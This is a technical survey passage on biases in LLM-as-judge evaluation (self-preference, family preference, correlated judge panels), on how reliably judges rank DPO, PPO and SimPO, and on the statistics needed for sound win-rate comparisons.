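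Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so researchers need another way to judge quality. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "gold" judgments as a stand-in for true quality and measures how far a judge's scores for its own answers depart from them. These judgments were majority votes of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none of them related to the models under test. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) separates self-preference from quality with a statistical model, and criticises earlier work for assuming that people and language models use a rating scale in the same way. Both corrections depend on the accuracy of the outside judgments. For example, if the gold judges and the tested judge all overrate headings and lists, the comparison won't count that as bias.

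### How much of the measured bias is just poor judgment?

Roytburg and colleagues object that even tests with known correct answers can be misleading. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which answer is right. If it then guesses, it will choose its own wrong answer about half the time, even if it doesn't favour itself.

To allow for this, they replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and keep the correct answer it competes against. If the judge chooses its own wrong answer 40% of the time and the other model's 35% of the time, only the 5-point difference counts as self-preference. They applied this test to four earlier experimental designs, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and the two 2025 papers from teams led by researchers named Chen. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured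 self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

The correction did not remove the bias for every judge. These are some of the results on AlpacaEval's instructions, where the "correct" answer is the one the gold judges preferred.

| Judge | Chose its own worse answer (%) | Excess over another model's worse answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 49.8 | −0.2 |
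| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 22.3 | 11.9 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 43.5 | 22.9 |

The smallest Qwen model seemed the most biased of the four, but it was close to guessing. The largest chose its own answer least often when that answer was worse, yet it had the most self-preference after the correction. The corrected figure matters more for ranking models, because a judge that is especially lenient towards its own answers gives one model an advantage, while one that accepts every model's bad answers equally adds noise.

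*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges favour their own answers over others of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. The researchers measured how often each judge chose its own answer from such pairs, and subtracted a baseline calculated from comparisons that didn't include its own answers. They left out judges that couldn't reliably identify the better answer when scores differed by at least 2.5 points, because a judge that guesses would look unbiased.

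They found that more capable judges were often no less biased, and sometimes more so. But the definition of equal quality is fairly loose. GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the definition's 0.25-point limit. On deliberately difficult cases, the method agreed with three experts 79.8% of the time about whether two answers were equal. Some apparent self-preference could therefore be a judge correctly rating its own answer as slightly better.

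The two 2026 studies conflict less than their main claims suggest. Roytburg and colleagues show that most of the earlier estimates were too high, but their results still show a clear bias in some larger models, which fits what Yang and colleagues found. Researchers can't use either result to correct win rates by a fixed amount, because the bias varies so much between judges.

Self-preference has partial remedies. Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, which reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5%. Feng suggests disguising authorship by altering the wording of the answers. This made judges more accurate, although not every alteration helped. In a comparison of training methods, it could also erase stylistic differences that people care about.

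### Twelve judges and Arena's voters

Arena compared judges with its own voters in *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, published in September 2026. It reports that language models choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose those answers. This increase is relative, so if people chose a model's answers in 40% of its comparisons, the model would choose them in 68%.

Han and Kim report an analysis in which twelve models judged 1,460 English comparisons from 2026. Most judges favoured their own answers and those of sibling models, and the judges agreed with each other far more often than with the human voter. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

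Both results measure disagreement with voters rather than error, and each comparison has only one vote. But noise in the votes alone would not make judges favour their own answers in particular. Whatever its cause, the gap matters to a researcher who wants to know what Arena's users would prefer, and asking those users is much better than relying on judges, even when the judges all agree.

### Do judges favour related models?

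Models from one company often share training data and methods, so a judge might favour related models much as it favours itself. The simplest test compares how often a judge chooses answers from its own model family with how often it chooses those from other families. Awuni and colleagues show that this test mostly measures answer quality. Across the four families they studied, its result had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the family's answers.

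Awuni and colleagues measure family preference by keeping the candidate fixed and comparing judges. If the Llama judge picks Llama's answers 70% of the time and the other judges pick them 65% of the time, Llama's family preference is 5 points. A simpler test that looks only at the Llama judge's choices can mistake better answers for bias. If Llama's answers are the best and every judge, including Llama, picks them 65% of the time, that test would wrongly suggest that the Llama judge is biased.

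By this measure, all four families favoured their own models, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. The overall estimate was 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4), and the effect remained when the researchers used human consensus to control for quality. Accounting for the probability the judge assigned to the text reduced the estimated preference by 61%. This suggests that judges favour writing that resembles what they would produce, though the researchers don't claim to have proved the cause.

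Han and Kim's results show why the choice of comparison matters. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each judge's scores and the voters' scores for three companies' models.

| Judge | Anthropic's models | Google's models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 |
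| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 |

A judge's company is a poor guide to which models it will overrate. Flash-Lite, a Google model, seems to favour Google's models strongly, but Claude Haiku favours them nearly as much. Opus and Sonnet rank Claude Opus 4 fourth of nine systems, whereas the voters rank it seventh. Yet GPT-6 Luna favours Anthropic's models more than either, and Haiku marks them down. All five judges also rate Mistral's and Alibaba's models lower than voters do. Five judges are too few to estimate preference for related models well, and leaving out Luna, which ran without reasoning, would considerably change the result for Anthropic's models.

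The effect may also depend on the task. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters judge the same stories and found that they favoured stories from their own family only slightly.

Models from different companies can become related through training. When a developer fine-tunes a model on answers written by GPT-4, the model may pick up some of GPT-4's style, and a GPT-4 judge may then overrate it. Researchers call this preference leakage. According to tianpan.co's *The LLM-as-Judge Ensemble That Agreed Because All Judges Were the Same Family* (2026), the 2025 paper *Preference Leakage* lists three ways the judge can be related to the model that generated the training data: they can be the same model, one can inherit from the other, or they can belong to the same family.

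Preference labels can have a similar effect, even though they contain no text written by the judge. A model trained on a judge's labels learns to produce what that judge prefers. This may be why AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators rated the PPO model trained on their labels as an improvement when people did not.

### When does the bias cancel between two methods?

A judge that favours certain models won't necessarily rank training methods wrongly. On the log-odds scale of the Bradley–Terry model, let θ be a model's strength and s the extra credit it gets from the judge for resembling the judge's own writing. For method m and reference model b,

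log-odds(m beats b) = (θ_m − θ_b) + (s_m − s_b).

Subtracting one method's result from another's removes everything to do with the reference model and leaves

(θ₁ − θ₂) + (s₁ − s₂).

The bias cancels out when two methods are compared if their models resemble the judge equally. This is a reasonable assumption when the methods start from the same SFT model, use the same preference data and change the model's writing to a similar degree. The bias cancels even if the judge wrote the reference answers. Suppose two methods would have win rates of 50% and 52% with an unbiased judge, but the judge used favours its own reference answers by 7 points. The win rates fall to about 43% and 45%, so the second method still ranks higher, but the researcher would wrongly conclude that both methods lose to the reference.

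The bias doesn't cancel if only one method trains on the judge's writing. If the first method also trains on answers from the judge's model and gains 4 points for resembling them, it scores 47% and overtakes the second. This could easily happen when a researcher compares a method that fine-tunes on a stronger model's answers with one that learns from the trained model's own answers.

Sharing the data is not always enough either. If the judge supplied the preference labels, a method that learns them more thoroughly will also learn more of the judge's preferences. Some of these will match people's preferences, so part of the method's higher score is legitimate. The rest is leakage, which will benefit methods unequally because they differ in how strongly they optimise. Such differences did not distort the ranking of the four methods in AlpacaFarm's validation.

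Position bias also mostly cancels out if every method's answers appear in the same position relative to the same reference. Judging each pair in both orders is still safer, because position will decide more verdicts for methods whose answers are closer in quality to the reference's.

### Can a panel of judges correct the bias?

If each judge favours a different model family, combining several judges should reduce the effect of each one's favouritism. When one of five judges overrates a model by 7 points and the other four are fair, averaging their win rates reduces the error to 1.4 points. Averaging helps less when the judges make the same mistakes.

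Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent evidence a panel provides. Nine judges decided whether one text contradicted or followed from another, a task with known answers. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors and k is the number of judges, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth only 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. More judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the formula never exceeds 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. About half of these shared errors came from seeing contradictions too often.

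Asking one model several times is even less useful. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, repeated votes from a Qwen judge had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 with each other on LLMBar. By the same formula, any number of these votes is equivalent to at most 1.06 independent votes. For a MiniMax judge, whose votes had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71, the limit is about 1.5.

Han and Kim found shared disagreement in pairwise comparisons too. In 2,351 comparisons where three inexpensive judges from different companies all named a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. In some of these cases the voter probably made an unusual choice, which would lead every good judge to disagree. Much of the disagreement averaged out when Han and Kim compared whole systems, but a majority vote still did no better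 than the best single judge.

Showing each pair of responses in both orders and adding judges can't remove a bias that all the judges share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match how the model described itself, while human ratings of the same behaviour did not. Length, formatting and enthusiasm didn't explain the difference. A researcher who checked only whether the judges agreed with each other would have missed the problem.

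Changing a panel's membership also affects the results, altering 18.5% of pairwise outcomes in Awuni and colleagues' study relative to a panel with all four families equally represented. Leaving out every judge related to a candidate is an obvious precaution, but on a leaderboard it can mean losing many comparisons. In Han and Kim's data, excluding comparisons that involved a judge's own company would have removed 31% to 63% of the sample. The precaution is much easier to take when the candidates are training methods applied to one base model, since the researcher only has to avoid judges related to that model, the reference model and whichever models supplied the training answers or labels.

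## Can judges tell PPO, DPO and their variants apart?

Researchers who propose a new preference-learning method usually compare it with DPO by training models with both methods on the same data and having a language model judge the results. Judges can usually separate methods with very different win rates, but these comparisons haven't established which variant of DPO is best. Their ranking changes with the tuning, the preference labels, the base model and sometimes the judge.

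### The SimPO experiments

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed a variant of DPO that became a standard point of comparison. Both methods calculate a reward for each answer from the probability that the trained model gives it. If π(y) is that probability, π₀(y) is the probability before preference training and |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, then

DPO reward = β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

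SimPO reward = (β / |y|) log π(y).

Training raises the reward of the preferred answer above that of the rejected one, and SimPO also requires a minimum gap, γ, between them. SimPO divides each answer's log probability by its length because every extra token lowers the total. When Meng and colleagues left out this division, the model wrote long, repetitive answers, and its length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

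The SimPO paper tested its method in four settings. In the two "base" settings, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on example conversations, then trained it on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. In the two "instruct" settings, they started from a model that its developer had already tuned to follow instructions. This model wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model called PairRM picked the best and worst. Within a setting, every method started from the same model and used the same pairs. GPT-4 Turbo then judged the results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

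| Setting | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%), DPO / SimPO | Arena-Hard (%), DPO / SimPO | Average AlpacaEval 2 answer (characters), DPO / SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1 / 21.5 | 10.4 / 16.6 | 1,477 / 1,868 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 26.8 / 32.1 | 16.3 / 21.0 | 1,808 / 2,193 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2 / 22.0 | 15.9 / 23.4 | 1,585 / 1,795 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.3 / 44.7 | 32.6 / 33.8 | 1,883 / 1,825 |

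SimPO scored higher in all eight comparisons. In three settings its answers were also 13% to 26% longer, and the length correction may not remove all of that advantage. In the remaining setting, SimPO's answers were slightly shorter than DPO's and it still led by 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, which is better evidence that its lead isn't just due to length. Its lead on Arena-Hard in that setting was only 1.2 points, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped.

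The order of the other methods depended heavily on the benchmark. With the Mistral instruct model, CPO, a variant that adds a supervised fine-tuning term, ranked first of nine preference methods on Arena-Hard but eighth on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. Its Arena-Hard answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's, and Arena-Hard did not correct for length. The paper's two tables for the Llama 3 base model also list the same three AlpacaEval 2 results but match them differently to CPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF, so the order of those three is uncertain.

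### Was the tuning equal?

Meng and colleagues tried the same four learning rates for every method. They also tried three values of β for DPO and twelve combinations of β and γ for SimPO. If they tested each of these settings at every learning rate, they chose the best of 12 DPO models and the best of 48 SimPO models.

A larger search gives a method more chances to score well by luck. If all the models were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 1.3 points, the best of 12 would score about 2.1 points too high on average, and the best of 48 about 2.9. The difference of 0.8 points is much smaller than SimPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2. But a larger search can also find settings that are truly better, so it might have helped DPO too.

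Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) show in *RainbowPO* how much a method's score can depend on such choices. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts and used the reward model ArmoRM to choose the preferred answers. DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 38.0% after one pass through the data and 43.7% after three passes with further tuning. Meng and colleagues' DPO model had reached 48.2% in a later experiment with the same base model, prompts and reward model.

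DPO's score therefore varied by 10 points, as much as the largest gap between DPO and SimPO in either paper. Each team generated its own training answers, and the two used different sampling settings for the final evaluation, which may explain part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues' combined method, RainbowPO, scored 51.7%, beating their own SimPO model at 48.4%. But Meng and colleagues had already reported 53.7% for SimPO, so a method's score in one paper can't simply be compared with a rival's score in another.

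The published uncertainties also leave out variation from the training seed, which controls random choices such as the order of the training examples. Meng and colleagues' experiments with Gemma 2 9B give a rough idea of that variation. Three SimPO models trained with slightly different learning rates scored between 71.0% and 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2, all above DPO's 67.8%. On Arena-Hard they scored between 58.3% and 59.1%, and DPO's 58.9% fell within that range.

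### Does a second judge agree?

Zhao and colleagues had both GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B Instruct judge their models. The table shows length-controlled win rates after one pass through the training data.

| Method | GPT-4 Turbo as judge (%) | Llama 3 70B as judge (%) | Average answer (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RainbowPO | 48.1 | 61.4 | 1,683 |
| SimPO | 48.0 | 61.9 | 1,730 |
| DPO | 38.0 | 55.5 | 1,989 |
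| KTO | 35.6 | 55.9 | 1,876 |
| IPO | 34.8 | 52.7 | 1,956 |
| CPO | 31.9 | 53.3 | 2,155 |
| ORPO | 22.9 | 48.4 | 1,914 |

The two judges ordered 18 of the 21 pairs of methods the same way, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.71. Both put RainbowPO and SimPO well ahead of the rest and ORPO last. The three pairs they reversed were adjacent in the ranking, so a researcher could trust the broad groups but not the order within them.

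Raw win rates were less stable. CPO, whose answers were the longest, ranked fourth with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and first with Llama 3 70B. After three passes through the data, GPT-4 Turbo put SimPO ahead of DPO by 0.6 points, while Llama 3 70B put DPO ahead by 1.7. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The judges disagreed more about small changes to a method. Zhao and colleagues added six components to DPO, one at a time. Both judges gave higher length-controlled scores when the researchers normalised for length or changed how they sampled the training answers. The other four components lowered the score with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and raised it with Llama 3 70B. Zhao and colleagues conclude that every component of RainbowPO is necessary, but that conclusion depends on the judge. Removing RainbowPO's modified version of DPO's comparison with the starting model lowered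 the score by 1.1 points with GPT-4 Turbo and raised it by 0.7 with Llama 3 70B.

### What do tests with answer keys show?

Meng and colleagues also ran their models on six tests with known answers, covering knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. DPO had the higher average in three of the four settings, by 0.1 to 0.6 points, and SimPO led by 0.1 in the fourth. So SimPO's clear lead with the judge didn't appear on these tests. The judge could still be right, since an answer can become clearer or more helpful without the model knowing more.

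Some of the methods the judge ranked highest made the model worse at mathematics, though. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, the three methods with the highest length-controlled win rates had the three lowest scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Across all nine preference methods, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −0.85, calculated from the published scores. DPO and SimPO lowered the model's GSM8K score from 69% to about 50%, while ORPO, which the judge ranked eighth, lowered it only to 65%.

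Users reported similar losses after Meng and colleagues released their Llama 3 models. The researchers then trained models with SimPO at several learning rates and tested them without worked examples in the prompt.

| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | GSM8K (%) | MMLU, general knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
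| SimPO, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

A researcher who tuned only for the judge would choose the last model, which lost 21 points on GSM8K. The middle learning rate kept most of the benefit and lost almost nothing. Gemma 2 9B showed hardly any trade-off. Its GSM8K score was 87.4% before SimPO and between 87.4% and 88.3% afterwards, so side effects measured on one base model may not carry over to another.

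### Is PPO better than DPO?

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on five preference datasets. Both started from Tülu 2 13B and learned from the same preference pairs, but PPO also generated new answers during training. The paper evaluated the models on 11 benchmarks, most of which don't use pairwise judging.

PPO had the higher overall average on all five datasets, but by only 0.1 to 1.2 points, with a mean lead of 0.7. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. It led by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. A researcher using only that benchmark would have picked the same overall winner, but would have overstated its lead and missed its lower truthfulness.

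Even tests of the same skill seem to conflict. Ivison and colleagues average AlpacaEval 1, AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval into an instruction-following score. IFEval uses a program to check whether an answer obeys instructions, such as a required format. PPO led DPO by only 0.1 points on the combined score, even though it did better on both versions of AlpacaEval. If the score is a simple average, PPO must have done about three points worse on IFEval.

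The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of method. With DPO, switching between the five datasets changed the overall average by up to 6.3 points. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) also kept DPO fixed while varying the data, and found that a smaller, carefully selected mixture outperformed larger individual datasets. If two papers use different preference data, a difference between their methods' scores may reflect the data more than the methods.

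*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* reports that PPO beat DPO in every experiment, including programming tasks as well as the human comparison on dialogue. It gives a simple example of how DPO can go wrong. Suppose a model writes answers A and B half the time each and never writes C. The training data contains one comparison, in which A is preferred to B. If a and b are the new probabilities of A and B, DPO minimises

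log(1 + (b/a)^β).

This reaches its minimum whenever b is zero and a is not. A model that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore satisfies DPO, although no one has judged C to be good. PPO avoids this result because its penalty for drifting from the starting model rules out answers that the starting model never wrote. Real models share what they learn between similar answers, so the example shows that this failure is possible but not how often it happens. It suggests that DPO needs preference data covering the kinds of answers the model might learn to write.

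The paper attributes PPO's success partly to technical choices such as large training batches. A weak PPO result in another study may therefore come from a poor implementation. The paper's best-known programming result, a rise from 16.4% to 22.4% on competition problems, compares PPO with the earlier model AlphaCode, not with DPO.

### Does SimPO's lead hold in newer work?

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found the opposite order for DPO and SimPO. It studied whether models can learn from pairs in which both answers come from weak models, and trained Tülu 3 8B with both methods on the same data. DPO scored 36.1% on AlpacaEval 2 and SimPO 28.4%. DPO also led by one point on average across 11 tests, but by only 0.3 points on the ten other than AlpacaEval 2.

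The researchers did tune the rival method, SimPO, trying up to 32 combinations of settings. However, their highest learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁷, the lowest that Meng and colleagues had tried. SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 score had risen steeply with the learning rate on Llama 3, so a higher rate might have closed the gap.

*ξ-DPO* (2026) argues that SimPO's two settings, β and γ, are hard to tune. It replaces them with a single value calculated from the data and reports better results. If SimPO is hard to tune, comparisons with it partly measure how well the researchers tuned it.

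Researchers still test newer variants in much the same way. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025), for example, follows SimPO's training process and evaluates models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, still says that SimPO consistently outperforms DPO and recommends it as the default for most developers. That is too strong, given the reversal on Tülu 3 and the losses in mathematics.

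The table summarises how the main rankings changed under different conditions.

| What changed | Comparison | Did the order hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, same research team | SimPO above DPO | Yes on AlpacaEval 2 for five models; almost tied on Arena-Hard with Gemma 2 |
| Labels from ArmoRM instead of PairRM | SimPO above DPO | Yes with length control; tied at 47.5% without it |
| Labels from ArmoRM instead of PairRM | KTO above ORPO | No, a 4.6-point lead became a 4.0-point deficit |
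| Judge | SimPO above DPO | Yes with length control; reversed without it after three passes |
| Research team, base model and data | SimPO above DPO | No, DPO led by 7.7 points on Tülu 3 |
| Tests with answer keys | SimPO above DPO | Mostly no, but the differences were small |
| Preference dataset | PPO above DPO | Yes on the overall average for all five datasets |
| Type of test | PPO above DPO | Yes for coding, safety and reasoning; no for truthfulness |

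### Which measures predict what people will like?

A reward model that labels training data can also determine how good the final model turns out to be. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* had Arena users vote on models trained with different reward models and tested which offline measures predicted those votes. The resulting benchmark is called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

The researchers used reward models instead of people to label preferences. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produced 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored them all. For each prompt, the researchers paired each reward model's top answer with a rejected answer from a random place in its ranking, using the same place for every reward model. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's labels.

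The best copy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, had an Arena rating of 1216, and the worst had 1172. A 44-point lead means winning about 56% of comparisons. Four of the nine copies were rated slightly below the original model, which had 1178, though the differences were within the margin of error. DPO alone therefore didn't guarantee an improvement that people noticed.

The researchers compared these ratings with two groups of offline measures. For the first, the reward models judged 16,038 pairs of answers that Arena users had already voted on, written by 20 well-known models. The second used questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science, programming, general knowledge and instruction following. For each question, one language model wrote 32 answers, and the researchers measured how well each reward model separated the correct ones from the incorrect ones.

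A reward model's accuracy on single human comparisons best predicted the final votes. The Spearman and Kendall correlations between its ranking of the 20 models and the human ranking had almost no relationship with the votes, and RewardBench scores had a negative relationship with them. Accuracy on checkable questions, particularly in mathematics, also predicted the votes, but less well than accuracy on human preferences.

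This can be consistent with the finding that a judge can rank systems well despite weak individual verdicts, because ranking systems and labelling training data are different tasks. To rank 20 models, a reward model only has to give better models higher scores on average, whereas labelling training data requires it to choose between answers from the same model to the same prompt. A reward model that recognises the style of strong models might therefore rank models well but label training data badly. The researchers give a similar explanation, that single comparisons provide more detailed information than whole rankings.

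They also found that a reward model's weakest categories may matter more than its average, perhaps because training exploits its weaknesses. Accuracy calculated this way correlated at about 0.80 with the final ratings. The paper's overall result was 0.77.

With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared dozens of measures, and the best of 50 unrelated measures would typically reach about 0.7 by chance. Accuracy did well across many categories, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but the exact figure needs to be checked in a new test. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) adds that accuracy is too coarse a measure because it treats all mistakes as harmful, when their effects on training vary. For example, a mistake about an answer the language model almost never writes may hardly matter.

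PPE shows that people can detect the effects of changing only the reward model. However, every copy of the model was trained with DPO. The paper warns that PPO may need different qualities in a reward model, because PPO generates new answers during training and may be more prone to overoptimisation.

### When the same model labels and judges

When one judge both labels the training data and evaluates the trained models, preference leakage can reverse the order of two methods. Suppose method A gains 6 points from improvements that people also value and 4 points from features that only the judge rewards. Method B gains 8 and 1 points, respectively. The judge ranks A first, by 10 points to 9, but people would rank B first, by 8 to 6.

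An independent judge would rank B first too. But a judge from another company may not be fully independent. If it shared three quarters of the first judge's peculiar preferences, A would gain 9 points and B 8.75, and A would still come first. Reward models create the same problem if they were trained on the evaluating judge's labels.

SimPO's base settings were partly circular, because GPT-4 had labelled UltraFeedback and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results. In those settings, SimPO led DPO by an average of 5.1 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. The lead was 4.9 points with PairRM's labels and 5.5 with ArmoRM's, so it doesn't seem to depend on GPT-4's. This is only a rough check, because the settings also differed in other ways.

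RainbowPO separated the roles more clearly by using ArmoRM to choose the preferred answers and two other models to judge the results. But one of those judges, Llama 3 70B, belongs to the same family as the model being trained, and ArmoRM is also built on a Llama 3 model. A preference for Llama's style could distort the ranking if some methods preserved more of that style than others.

Ivison and colleagues trained one DPO model on AlpacaFarm's human labels and another on its GPT-4 labels. The model trained on GPT-4 labels scored 1.8 points higher on instruction following and 1.5 points higher on reasoning. GPT-4 models judged two of the three instruction-following tests, so a preference shared by labeller and judge could explain some of that gain, but it can't easily explain the gain in reasoning. The model trained on GPT-4 labels also had twice as many training examples, so it is unclear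 how much of either gain came from the source of the labels.

Human votes provide a stronger check. In Meng and colleagues' experiment, training Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO on ArmoRM's labels raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 26.0% to 48.2%, a gain of about 170 Elo points. In the PPE experiment, DPO with ArmoRM's labels raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by only 11 Elo points with Arena voters, or about a 52% win rate against the original. The two gains aren't directly comparable, because the PPE model had a newer starting point and far fewer training pairs. But the gap is large enough to suggest that a big gain on AlpacaEval 2 doesn't guarantee a similar gain with people. Answers without useful content have also scored highly on such benchmarks.

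In one encouraging case, Gemma 2 9B rose from 36th to 25th place on Arena after SimPO training, so voters recognised an improvement that the automatic judge had also found. But Meng and colleagues submitted only their best SimPO model, so the votes don't show whether people would have preferred it to the DPO version.

To test for circularity directly, researchers could train every method once on each of two unrelated judges' labels, then have both judges evaluate all the models. If a method ranked higher only when the same judge provided the labels and evaluated the models, it would probably be learning that judge's peculiar preferences. No published comparison of PPO, DPO and SimPO appears to include this test.

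## How many comparisons and human labels does a reliable ranking need?

Many preference-learning methods differ by only a few points. A gap that small could disappear with different instructions, another training run, or human judges. More verdicts from the automatic judge reduce the first risk but not the other two.

### Sampling error on 805 instructions

If there are no ties, a win rate w over n instructions has a standard error of

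√(w(1 − w)/n).

A win rate of 50% on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions has a standard error of 1.76 percentage points. If two methods' win rates had independent errors, the difference between them would have a standard error of √2 × 1.76 = 2.5 points. The win rates would then have to differ by 1.96 × 2.5 = 4.9 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the 95% level.

A researcher planning a study should assume that it will need even more data. If the true difference were 4.9 points, half of all studies would measure a smaller one and fail to detect it. The true difference would have to be 7 points for 80% of studies to detect it.

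Two methods tested on the same instructions don't have independent errors. Where the reference answer is poor, both will probably win, and where it is excellent, both will probably lose. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each instruction and calculating the standard error from these differences. If r is the correlation between the two models' scores, then

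SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B).

| Correlation between the methods' scores | Standard error of the difference (points) | Observed difference needed (points) | True difference that 80% of studies would detect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 3.8 |

For example, suppose method A wins and B loses on 120 of the 805 instructions, B wins and A loses on 90, and they have the same result on the rest. A leads by 30/805, or 3.7 points. The paired standard error is 1.8 points, so the lead is barely significant. Treating the two win rates as independent would raise the standard error to 2.5 points, and the lead would no longer be significant.

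Miller also gives a formula for the number of instructions a study needs. To detect a true difference δ 80% of the time,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²,

where v is the variance of the per-instruction differences. With a correlation of 0.5 and win rates near 50%, v is 0.25. Detecting a 2-point difference would then take about 4,900 instructions, six times as many as AlpacaEval has.

Part of the variance v comes from randomness in the models' answers, which a researcher can average out by generating several answers to each instruction. In Miller's example, a second answer per question removes a third of a score's variance, and additional answers could remove at most two thirds in total. He advises against lowering the sampling temperature instead, because this changes the model under test and can increase the variance between questions.

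Extra verdicts on one instruction don't count as extra instructions. A judge that sees 805 pairs in both orders gives 1,610 verdicts, but a researcher who treats them as independent will underestimate the error. The same applies to follow-up questions and repeated answers. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test with several questions per passage. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that makes this correction, which still seems to be uncommon. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a 2026 study by Messing found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

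Comparing many methods requires even stronger evidence. Seven methods form 21 pairs, so even if all seven were equally good, about one pair would differ significantly by chance. The simplest remedy, a Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate by 21. With a correlation of 0.5, two methods would then have to differ by 5.4 points instead of 3.5. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) presents a single statistical model for such cases and argues that claims about rankings need both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons.

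### Training seeds

All of these calculations treat the two trained models as fixed. But a claim about methods is a claim about the models they would usually produce, and a second run with another seed gives a different model. If σ is the standard deviation between runs of one method and k is the number of runs of each method, then

variance of the difference = sampling variance + 2σ²/k.

Suppose σ is 1.5 points and the paired sampling error is 1.8. With one run of each method, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, so the methods must differ by 5.4 points. Unlimited instructions would lower the required difference only to 4.2 points, because adding instructions doesn't reduce the variation between runs. Five runs of each method on the original 805 instructions would lower it to 3.9 points.

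Estimates of σ vary by task. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when a model was retrained with the same data and settings but new seeds, results varied by roughly twice the error bar that researchers usually quote. *QLPO* (2026) compares two reinforcement learning methods over three seeds. Their accuracy differed by 0.3 to 0.4 points, while the standard deviation between runs was 0.4 to 0.7. The difference in answer length was much clearer, as the new method shortened answers by 27% on one model and 49% on another. Large effects can easily exceed seed variation. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a variant of DPO beat a baseline that involved no random training by an average of 10 to 15 times the standard deviation between runs.

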